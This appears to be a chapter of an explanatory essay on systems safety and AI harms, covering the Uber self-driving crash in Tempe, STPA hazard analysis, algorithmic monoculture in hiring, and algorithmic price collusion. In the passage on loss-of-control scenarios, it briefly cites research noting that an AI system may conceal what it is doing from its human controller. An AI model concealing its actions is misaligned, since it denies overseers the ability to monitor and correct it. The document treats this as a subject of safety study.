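Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time. The software missed this because it discarded an object's earlier positions each time it reclassified it, and it treated any object with no history as stationary. It also did not allow for pedestrians who meant to cross outside a crosswalk.

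Uber's engineers built in the pause on braking because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator when the pause began. If braking within set limits could still prevent a crash after the pause, the software would brake. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

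Without these two rules, the car would still have hit Herzberg at about 31 mph instead of 39, because Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 metres per second squared for each second. Over the last 1.2 seconds, braking that built up at this rate would have reduced the car's speed by an extra ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or about 8 mph.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite this as an effect of existing pressures on AI developers, but Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB technical reasons. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect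 sensors, but a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pedestrian or hit it at a much lower speed.

The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her last glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

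The chain of events is that Herzberg entered the road, the software misjudged her path and suppressed braking, and the operator looked up too late. The NTSB gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" and lists several contributing factors, including Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs. But several causes pass the but-for test, unlike in the ten-firm case, where no firm did. An attentive operator or Volvo's braking system would probably have prevented the crash. In a simulation Uber ran later, its improved software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The chain does not show which of these causes matters most for preventing the next crash.

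### Decisions before the drive

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In the 11 months to February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash, who had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety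 management.

Outside supervision was also weak. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars with a person inside. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, invited developers to submit safety self-assessments but neither required nor evaluated them. By the time of the National Transportation Safety Board's report, 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California.

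The NTSB gave one person's inattention as the "probable cause", but it addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: Uber, NHTSA, Arizona and an association of state vehicle regulators. Warning operators to pay attention would have done little, because people are poor at monitoring machines that rarely fail, and they get worse at it as the machines improve.

This also makes it unsafe to multiply the failure rates of the software and the operator as if they were independent. Suppose the software misses one hazard in 1,000 and the operator catches nine out of ten of those, so that one in 10,000 gets past both. If engineers make the software ten times better but the operator relaxes and catches only half of the missed hazards, the figure falls to one in 20,000, rather than the one in 100,000 it would reach if the operator stayed as attentive as before.

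### Normal accidents and drift

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems make serious accidents almost inevitable. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where several small faults combined in a way the operators could not understand at the time. Perrow blamed complex interaction, where parts of a system affect each other in ways nobody planned, and tight coupling, where one event follows another too quickly for people to step in. He called these accidents normal because they come from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent. He also warned that extra safety devices can make matters worse by adding new interactions.

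The Tempe crash partly fits this account. The coupling was tight, since the software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The two braking systems interfered with each other, as Perrow would have predicted. But the accident was not inevitable. Within nine months Uber had changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands should take priority, so both systems could run together.

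The danger was also foreseeable. Uber taught its operators to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks, and the operators routinely encountered them. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw lessons for AI from past disasters. The Uber case supports their argument that people usually knew about the hazards but, for social, political or economic reasons, did not act. They reject the common idea that such disasters are freak results of unforeseeable interactions.

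In a 1997 paper, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained how this happens. He pictured an organisation's daily work as moving within three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the organisation, crossing the second makes the workload unbearable, and crossing the third results in an accident. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy by cutting costs, and staff push it away from overwork by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures move it towards the accident boundary, which nobody can see clearly. If there are several layers of protection, removing one usually has no visible effect, so people conclude it was unnecessary.

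Uber removed or weakened several layers in this way. It switched off Volvo's automatic braking, limited its own, and removed the second operator from each car. There was little warning in its accident record. In the 18 months before the crash, its test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the test car. Rasmussen's theory fits the pattern, but the evidence for cost pressure is thin. The NTSB records that using a single operator per car let Uber run more cars, but it does not record that managers felt they had to do this to save money or keep up with rivals.

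### The crash as a control structure

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed this line of thought into a model of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes safety as a problem of control instead of preventing failures. Accidents happen when a system's controls do not enforce its **safety constraints**, the conditions that must hold for it to stay safe, such as a car keeping a safe distance from people.

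A **controller** is a person, organisation or piece of software that can influence a process through **control actions**, such as braking or issuing a rule. It uses **feedback** from the process to form a **process model**, which is its estimate of the process's current state, and chooses its next action based on that model. A controller can follow its rules perfectly and still cause an accident if its process model is wrong. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, gives the example of a spacecraft that crashes because vibration from its landing legs produces a false signal that it is on the ground, and its computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air.

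Controllers can also control one another, so an analyst can draw the Tempe crash as a hierarchy:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback | Gaps in March 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Set vehicle standards | Voluntary self-assessments | No standards for self-driving systems and no evaluation of the assessments |
| Arizona | Allow or suspend testing | Almost none before an accident | No application or safety plan to examine |
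| Uber's managers | Set braking rules, staffing and phone policy | Camera recordings, reports of misconduct | Few checks of the recordings, no dedicated safety manager |
| Operator | Take over steering and brakes | View of the road, tablet, alerts | No alert when the braking pause began |
| Driving software | Steer, brake, sound alerts | Radar, lidar and cameras | No memory of an object's path after reclassifying it |

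The table shows two kinds of weakness that a list of broken parts would not include. First, parts can work as designed while the system is unsafe. The NTSB found no mechanical defects, the driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, and the braking pause worked as Uber had specified. Second, there were similar gaps in monitoring at several levels. The software lost track of Herzberg, managers seldom checked what operators were doing, and Arizona had no procedure for checking what Uber was doing.

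The operator broke a clear rule, though, so the crash is not a pure example. Leveson and Thomas describe a purer one from Washington state, in which car ferries and anti-theft devices all worked as their owners wanted. A rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The motion of the ferries triggered the devices, and ferry service stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks.

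Such cases are the main objection to judging a system's safety by the reliability of each part. Leveson and Thomas cite an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in ten million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

A control structure resembles a causal graph, since its arrows show which parts of a system can influence others. But it pairs control actions with feedback, so it contains loops and cannot be a directed acyclic graph. It also has no equations. An analyst can see from the diagram that Arizona had no feedback on Uber's testing, but cannot use it to calculate how much an application procedure would have reduced the chance of a crash.

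### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding hazards using such a diagram. Engineers normally use it while designing a system, and Leveson has a separate method for investigating accidents. Applying STPA to the Tempe crash afterwards shows how it works, but hindsight makes the method look easier than it is.

The first step is to state the losses to be prevented and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is a death or injury, and the hazard is the test car coming too close to a person on the road. Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions around it. A pedestrian outside a crosswalk is one of those conditions, so Uber's engineers could not have dismissed her as someone who should not have been there.

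Each hazard then implies a safety constraint, here that the car must keep a safe distance from people. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints that limit the damage if a hazard occurs anyway. Uber's software broke a constraint of this second kind by design, because it would not brake hard unless it could avoid the crash altogether.

The second step is to draw the control structure. The third is to ask how each control action could become unsafe, which can happen in four ways:

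- The controller does not act when it should. The software did not brake hard for Herzberg.
- The controller acts when it should not. Starting Uber's system turned off Volvo's emergency braking.
- The controller acts too early, too late or in the wrong order. The operator turned the wheel when the car was less than half a metre from Herzberg.
- The controller acts for too long or not long enough. The pause on braking took up a full second of the 1.2 that remained.

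Whether an action is unsafe depends on the circumstances. Waiting one second before braking is sensible if the software has mistaken a plastic bag for a child, but dangerous if the child is real.

The last step is to explain why a controller might act unsafely, or why a safe instruction might have no effect. The software had a wrong process model because it discarded old positions. The operator probably had one too, since dozens of uneventful trips suggested that the car could drive safely without supervision. The phone ban was a safe instruction, but Uber did little to check that operators followed it.

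Each explanation suggests a remedy. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep a record of an object's path, removed the braking pause and put a second person back in the car. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime if the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. STPA would have led to similar proposals, but it does not rank them. An analyst can trace each proposal to the loss it would help to prevent, but needs tests or simulations to learn which would prevent the most crashes.

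Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, such as fault trees, STPA found all the accident scenarios those methods found and many more, at a lower cost. But they developed STPA, and their handbook gives no figures for these comparisons. Finding more scenarios also does not necessarily lead to fewer accidents.

### Applying the method to AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tested whether STPA works for very different kinds of AI systems, using three cases: a Dutch statistical model that warns doctors of blood infections in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns to adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to make storyboards. They relied mainly on a meeting with a developer and a published paper for the first case, met two researchers monthly for eight months for the second, and held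 eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants for the third. Rismani then carried out STPA's four steps for each case and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts.

They found that the steps carried over with some changes, which they collected in a guideline called PHASE. The losses had to include more than injury and damage, so for the image generators they listed loss of creativity and loss of diversity. The roles in the control structure could also change. The infection warning is advice if doctors are free to ignore it, but it becomes a controller if the hospital requires them to act on it. The guideline also allows for AI systems gaining new abilities through retraining or wider use, after which safeguards designed for the old version no longer fit.

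The infection warning also shows why testing a model by itself is not enough. The model could pass an audit for accuracy and fairness, and a baby could still die because a doctor misunderstood an alert or trusted it too much. Rismani and colleagues trace such a death to several possible gaps, such as in the training data or the doctor's understanding, and note that two gaps may cause it only when they occur together.

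This is good evidence that analysts can use STPA on AI systems, but weaker evidence that they should prefer it. The study did not compare PHASE with another method or follow the systems to see whether fewer people came to harm. One person did most of the analysis, and Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and assumptions.

The analysis would also miss the loss of diversity, because it covered only the making and sharing of a particular storyboard. That boundary was chosen to find hazards that somebody could control, and an artist can change a prompt or decide not to publish an image. But if thousands of artists produce similar work because they use the same generator, the loss occurs across all their storyboards and can't be detected in any one of them.

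Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the same ideas to the fear that people will lose control of AI. They take the simplest arrangement, in which a human controller supervises a process that contains an AI system, and go through each part of the loop to list what could go wrong. The AI system may conceal what it is doing, or act faster than a person can respond. But several of the scenarios depend on people and institutions:

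- Nobody sets a safety constraint because each organisation thinks it is somebody else's job, or because they cannot agree on one.
- A company sees that it should switch a system off but has come to depend on it.
- A government relaxes its rules after a few years without an accident, although it may only have been lucky.

The last of these is Rasmussen's drift at the level of a whole country. Barrett and colleagues suggest regular audits to look for weakened controls before anything goes wrong. The list is a useful set of prompts, but it contains no estimates of how likely each scenario is, and its only worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor chats.

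Kroll and colleagues focus on the organisations that build AI. They collect warning signs from past disasters, including constant time pressure, a reluctance to pass on bad news and safety procedures that people follow only for show. For example, business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX, and a series of fatal accidents followed. One of their AI examples is an American health care algorithm that used the cost of patients' past treatment to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had received less care for the same conditions, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not notice this problem.

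These examples show how such habits can contribute to a disaster, but not how often they do. Kroll and colleagues work backwards from disasters, so their sample leaves out organisations that were just as rushed but had no accident. They also reject the study of risks from hypothetical future AI as a distraction. Barrett and colleagues use the same theory to study those risks, so systems safety by itself does not settle which systems deserve attention.

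### Harms without agreed losses or a controller

STPA requires that the people concerned agree on which losses to prevent, and that somebody has enough authority to prevent them. The Tempe crash easily met both requirements, because nobody disputed that Herzberg's death was a loss and Uber could change its own cars. A harm that builds up across a whole society may not meet either requirement.

People may disagree about whether an AI system that changes how they work or whom they confide in has harmed them at all. Barrett and colleagues point to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. People can still agree on particular losses, and many who disagree about AI would agree that it should not kill anyone. STPA can also help somewhat where they disagree. It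 links every safety constraint to a loss, so an analyst can include the disputed losses and show which constraints would disappear if one of them were removed. Rismani and colleagues make the related point that once the losses are written down, others can see what the analyst left out and object.

A missing controller is harder to deal with. Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw a system's boundary around what its designers can at least partly control. In the ferry case, the ferry operator controlled the ships and the rental company controlled the devices, but nobody controlled the combination. Barrett and colleagues leave systems without a single controller for future work. But they say a model can be valuable even if it shows that no effective control is possible, because designers would then know not to build the system.

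Defenders of the method can extend this reply by treating the missing controller as a finding. Leveson and Thomas give the example of air traffic. If every airline chose its own routes and times, too many aircraft might try to land at Chicago at five o'clock. No airline could solve this alone, so the remedy is to add a controller, air traffic control, which may give some flights a worse route to keep all of them apart.

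The NTSB's recommendations after Tempe follow the same logic. The NTSB urged NHTSA to require safety assessments and evaluate them, and urged Arizona to examine applications before allowing tests. Arizona already had the authority to stop testing, since its governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash, but it had no way to learn about the danger beforehand. When the NTSB published its report 20 months after the crash, Arizona had not changed its rules, and other companies could still test as Uber had.

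A new controller does not always need the power to compel. Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary permit, and all six developers that tested there applied for one, apparently because they valued the state's approval. Each had to answer further questions before it could receive one. An approach that worked with six companies seeking a good reputation in one state may not work with competing AI developers, because a company that holds back could lose its place in the market.

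New controls can also backfire. California requires companies to report how often their self-driving systems disengage, which gives the state feedback. Critics cited in the NTSB's report point out that a company could improve its figures by letting the system keep driving when it should hand over to a person. STPA can help an analyst notice this possibility, but not judge whether the reports do more good than harm.

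"Inadequate control" may also explain too much. Leveson and Thomas count culture, insurance, the courts and even self-interest as forms of control. On such a broad definition, almost any harm shows that some control was inadequate, and we learn little from finding that nobody was in charge of a market. The finding becomes informative when it specifies what a controller would have to know and be able to do.

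In the ten-firm case, the safety constraint is that no more than five firms adopt the AI tool. Each firm controls only its own decision and has no reason to track how many others adopt. An STPA analyst would record that somebody needs to monitor the number of adopters and have the power to change the incentive. The analyst would still need the equations to learn how far the incentive must fall.

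## Job applicants screened by one vendor's algorithms

Many employers rely on the same software to decide which applicants a human will consider, though nobody controls the job market as Uber controlled its test cars. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. They worry that an applicant rejected by one employer's software will be rejected everywhere.

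The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which studied about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applications between December 2018 and December 2022. It gave the researchers its records under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not veto their findings. Reliance on a shared vendor is common. By May 2023, more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used algorithms from another vendor, HireVue.

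### From online games to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 short online games, which pymetrics uses to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and willingness to take risks. Twelve of the games are the same for every position. The company reuses a person's results if they apply to another of its clients within 330 days, so one bad session may affect their applications for most of a year.

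For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. On average, 41.8% of applications do not get one. Employers make the final decision, but a position attracts about 2,400 applications on average, too many for anyone to read. Bommasani and colleagues therefore treat the lack of a recommendation as a rejection, although they did not see whom the employers hired.

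The researchers found 42 models that more than one company used. Anyone who applied to two companies that shared a model, with the same stored results, got the same score from both. This happened to very few people, so most of the effect the researchers found must come from separate models that weigh the same game results in similar ways.

### Ten applications and no recommendation

Bommasani and colleagues grouped applicants by how many positions they had applied to and counted how many in each group received no recommendation. The share was 10% among those who applied to four positions and 4% among those who applied to ten. It was harder to work out how many would have received no recommendation by chance anyway.

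The average rejection rate is the wrong baseline for estimating how often ten independent decisions would all be rejections, because some positions turn down far more people than others. Using the average gives a chance of 0.418¹⁰, or about 0.016%, which would make the observed 4% almost 250 times as high as expected. If half of the people with ten applications chose only positions that reject 70% of applicants, and the other half chose only positions that reject 13.6%, the average would still be 41.8%, but 1.4% of these people would receive no recommendation even if every decision were independent.

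Bommasani and colleagues avoid this mistake by using the rejection rates of the positions that each person actually chose. For people with ten applications, the baseline is:

expected share = average over applicants of (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀)

Here r₁ is the share of all applicants turned down for the first position the person applied to, r₂ is the share for the second, and so on. The observed share was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. The 4% figure is uncertain because only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and about 21 of them received no recommendation. The figure for four applications is more certain because it covers nearly 36,000 people.

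The researchers checked the baseline against an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. It predicted that 57.7% of pairs of applications would get no reply from either company, close to the true figure of 58.2%. But Kline and his colleagues had deliberately made their invented applicants equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and ten human recruiters working separately might also agree about the weakest ones. The comparison shows that the formula is sound, but not that human decisions about the pymetrics applicants would have been statistically independent.

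Because a model always gives the same game results the same score, Bommasani and colleagues could also carry out an intervention that would be impossible with human recruiters. They asked pymetrics to score 1,000 random applicants with 495 models, including models for jobs the applicants had never applied for, and obtained results for 939. Each of the 939 passed at least 52 models.

Applying for 495 jobs is unrealistic, so the researchers then drew smaller samples for each applicant, using models that had screened some of the same people as the models that applicant had faced. A person would need 25 applications to bring the chance of no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent and 8 under the naive formula.

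### Racial disparities by position

US guidelines treat a gap in selection rates as a sign of possible discrimination if an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, the pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the vendor passes this test. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told HR Dive that pymetrics had published such pooled audits to show that its tools had no measurable bias.

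But the guidelines apply to each job separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) failed the four-fifths test for them, and these positions received about 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions (5.3%) failed, and they received about 15% of applications. If these positions had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have succeeded.

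Pooling hides such gaps by averaging them with better results for other positions. Suppose ten positions are equally popular. For nine of them, the algorithms recommend 60% of white applicants and 57% of Black applicants, but for the tenth they recommend 60% and 30%. The pooled rates are 60% and 54.3%, a ratio of about 0.9, although the ratio for the tenth position is only 0.5.

These gaps arose even though the games contain no obvious demographic information and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model. The gaps don't prove that anyone broke the law, since the researchers could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well. The data are also incomplete, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race.

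The finding matters for regulation because New York City, which requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, appears to allow auditors to merge data from different employers. Auditors should analyze each position separately to find discrimination, but they have to link each person's results across employers to find the people whom every employer rejects.

### The vendor as a common cause

The causal graph for these repeated rejections has one main path:

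vendor's games → stored game results → recommendations at ten positions → number of recommendations

The applicant's abilities also influence the game results, and each employer influences its own model by choosing which employees serve as examples. The games are a common cause of all ten decisions.

Suppose that one applicant in five does badly at the games and faces an 85% chance of rejection at each position, while everyone else faces a 30% chance. Each position then rejects 41% of applicants. The chance of being rejected for every position is 11% for people who apply to four and 3.9% for people who apply to ten. These invented numbers come close to the real results, though others would too.

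Now suppose some of the ten employers switch to tests of their own. Each new test also rejects 41% of applicants, but its results are unrelated to those of the games or any other test.

| Employers that switch | Applicants rejected by each employer | Chance of no recommendation from ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 3.9% |
| One | 41% | 1.9% |
| Five | 41% | 0.1% |
| All ten | 41% | 0.01% |

An auditor who saw only one employer's records would find a rejection rate of 41% in every case. The auditor could check that employer's model for racial bias, but could not learn what had happened to the same applicants at other employers.

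Unlike the firms in the ten-firm case, every employer here passes the but-for test, because a recommendation from any one of them would have ended the applicant's run of rejections. But each employer has only turned down one candidate among many, as employers routinely do, and none is responsible for the rejections coinciding. A single employer could halve the risk for the people in the example by switching tests, but only for those who applied to it.

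The vendor does not make the final decisions, though it seems the natural party to hold responsible. A lawsuit against Workday, another supplier of hiring software, depends partly on this point. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company told the court in November that it was "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It added that two different companies had built the disputed features and that each customer configures them, in effect denying that the applicants' rejections have a common cause. A federal judge had already allowed claims under California law to proceed, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

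The table rests on the assumption that the games themselves are to blame, which may be wrong. The one applicant in five might instead be a weak candidate who would fail any competent test. In that case the chance of no recommendation would stay at 3.9% however many employers switched. Bommasani and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart because they had no separate measure of ability. They do know that pymetrics reuses the same game results, so those results affect every recommendation. A trial in which rejected applicants replayed the games or took another vendor's test would help to show how much of a bad result is due to the applicant and how much to the games or the day.

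### Language models that make the same mistakes

Employers may get similar decisions even if they buy from different vendors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even if they came from different developers.

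The researchers also had 20 language models rate 60 résumés, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm. If each firm had picked applicants at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable for the job, so the gap does not measure unfairness.

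This is the same uncertainty as in the pymetrics data. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) show how much can depend on it. They reanalysed the multiple-choice data that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some turned slightly negative. But monoculture can itself make a question look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement, because any question that all these models got wrong looked hard. The excess agreement reappeared as they added models from other developers.

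Jo and colleagues also prove that any pattern of agreement among the models is consistent with a hidden factor that would make them independent once it was known. Agreement alone therefore cannot show whether employers share a faulty test or have all noticed the same real weakness in an applicant.

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tried to separate these possibilities by varying applicants' apparent race, sex and age but not their qualifications. They tested ten language models before and after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Each model chose between two invented candidates for a vacancy, 20 times for each version of a candidate. The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time.

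Post-training raised the exclusion rate from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about qualifications, which an employer would want. But the rates after post-training ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. Older candidates had an average exclusion rate of 20.1%, compared with 14.5% for younger ones, and eight of the ten models became less favourable to older candidates after post-training.

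Bone and colleagues conclude that regulators should measure how much firms' biases overlap, in addition to auditing individual models. That seems right, but their exclusion rates describe a narrower situation than a job market. Each candidate competed with one rival for one vacancy, and counted as excluded if nearly all the models preferred the rival. In a real market, the same person would face other rivals for other jobs.

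### Whether monoculture leaves more people without jobs

The most common objection to monoculture is that it shuts people out of work altogether. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that it cannot do this if the number of jobs is fixed. Suppose two firms each want one employee and rank three candidates in the same order. The first firm hires the top candidate, and the second hires the runner-up. One person is left without a job, as would happen if the firms had ranked the candidates differently.

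They accept one exception. If every firm hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, fewer people would find work under monoculture, but only because the firms would then offer fewer jobs.

This exception does not seem to cover the pymetrics data. A score of 0.5 is a fixed threshold, but it determines who gets a recommendation, and employers do not hire everyone they could. If they had the same number of vacancies either way, other applicants got the jobs that the rejected ones missed. The study therefore gives no reason to think that monoculture raises unemployment, but it does suggest that the same people receive more of the rejections.

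Hedden and Raghavan think getting past the screening has little value for someone who doesn't get the job. They also argue that people who fail it still had a chance, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the start of the season. This comparison is less convincing for someone who enters ten competitions and loses them all because of the same set of games.

In simulations by Kim and colleagues where each firm could hire only one person, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because they had more offers to choose from. The number of applications a person sent also mattered less. Sending 30 applications instead of one made a person about twice as likely to find work when all firms used the same model, but about seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Still, the gains may be uneven. According to *Correlation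 of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025), inequality between groups can rise if employers' rankings agree more closely for one group than for another.

Another objection is that monoculture prevents people from improving their prospects, because one bad score counts against them at firm after firm. Hedden and Raghavan answer that this describes a caricature, and that a sensible algorithm would take account of new qualifications and experience. The pymetrics system was close to that caricature, because for 330 days its recommendations depended on the same game results, however much experience an applicant gained.

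Hedden and Raghavan argue that monoculture could make the exclusion of a whole group either more or less likely, depending on how biased the available algorithms are. The pymetrics study cannot settle this because it has no comparable data from a market with many vendors. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that bias should be easier to detect when everyone uses one algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues could find the racial gaps because a single company held all the records, but the company's own pooled audits had missed them, and outsiders could examine the records only because the company agreed.

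The objections that Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously concern information. If firms judge candidates separately, their errors partly cancel out. The firms also take chances on different people, some of whom turn out better than expected. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a market with independent algorithms hired better candidates than one with a single algorithm of the same quality. A single algorithm that averaged all the independent judgements did better still, though they doubt anyone could build one in practice. They conclude that these objections have some force but are not decisive.

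### A limit on the loss to employers

Firms might still choose a shared algorithm that makes them worse off as a group. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that two firms may each have good reason to adopt the more accurate shared algorithm, even though they would hire better people on average if both relied on their own judgement. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) calculates how much worse off the firms can be. In its model, each firm chooses a shared or private source of advice, which gives it a ranking of the candidates. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate still available on its list.

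The total value of the people hired is provably at least half of what the best choice of advice would achieve. The proof compares the actual market with the best possible one. If firms that choose earlier have already hired candidates worth half of the best total, the result holds. Otherwise, candidates worth more than half of that total are still available when the firms that would hire them in the best possible market take their turns. Those firms could do well by switching to the better advice, so if they don't switch, they must already be doing at least as well.

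The proof requires that, for any two candidates, each source is at least as likely to rank the better one first as the worse one. Biased advice weakens the guarantee. If the correct order may be only 80% as likely as the wrong one, the best total could be up to 1 + 1/0.8² = 2.56 times the actual total, instead of twice. If rankings can be wrong in any way, this ratio has no fixed limit.

The result is only mildly reassuring, because losing half the value of all hires would be serious, though the loss will often be smaller. It also leaves out the harm that Bommasani and colleagues studied. Suppose two equally good candidates compete for the same one-year job every year. The total value to firms is the same whether the candidates take turns getting the job or one of them is rejected every time. The pymetrics data cannot be used to test the limit, because they do not show how well anyone performed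 at work.

### The whole market in one graph

Despite these disputes, an ordinary directed acyclic graph can represent the harm well if it covers the whole market rather than one employer. The graph also shows where to intervene. Employers could use different tests, and pymetrics could let people replay the games sooner. Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the study, favours adding some randomness to each firm's screening so that the same people do not always fail. How much each change would help depends on how much of the agreement reflects real ability.

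The main obstacle is access to data. US employers with at least 100 staff report their workforce's make-up to the government, but the figures are aggregated and anonymous, so officials cannot follow an applicant from one employer to the next. Discrimination law also offers little help to people rejected everywhere for reasons unrelated to race, sex, age or another protected trait. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies obtain records directly from vendors, which already have the results for many employers.

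The statistical problem resembles that of the linked factors in the cybercrime models, where treating variables as independent made the worst outcomes look less likely than they were. Hiring is easier to model in that the graph needs no loops, because the screening models do not react to one another as rival pricing systems can.

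## Pricing algorithms that raise prices without an agreement

When rival sellers let software set their prices, each program reacts to the others' latest prices. The programs may work as intended, earning their owners as much as possible over time, and customers may still pay more than under ordinary competition. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices high without an agreement, and algorithmic collusion when software produces this result without anyone having designed it to.

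### Two sellers and two prices

Suppose sellers A and B each choose a high or a low price every day. Each earns $100 if both choose the high price and $60 if both choose the low price. If only one chooses the low price, it takes most of the customers and earns $130, while the other earns $30. On any given day, a seller earns more with the low price whatever its rival does, so sellers who cared only about that day would both charge it. The low price is the competitive level, where neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone.

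Now suppose that both programs charge the high price if yesterday's two prices were equal, and the low price if they differed. Here is what happens if A cuts its price once:

| Day | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | High | High | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | Low | High | $130 | $30 |
| 2 | Low | Low | $60 | $60 |
| 3 | High | High | $100 | $100 |

A gains $30 on day 1 and loses $40 on day 2, so the cut was a mistake.

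A program can learn this by trial and error. Q-learning, a simple and popular method, keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price in each situation. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to see what happens. After each day it corrects the estimate for the price it chose:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (today's profit + 0.9 × best estimate for tomorrow)

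The 0.9 means that a dollar tomorrow is worth 90 cents today. At that rate, earning $100 every day is worth $1,000. A cut followed by one day of low prices is worth 130 + 0.9 × 60 + 0.81 × 1,000 = $994. Suppose A's program overestimates the value of a cut at $1,050, perhaps because B did not react to earlier cuts, but its other estimates are correct. The first cut that B answers lowers the estimate to about $1,042, and the fourteenth brings it below $1,000. After that, A's program keeps the high price except when it experiments.

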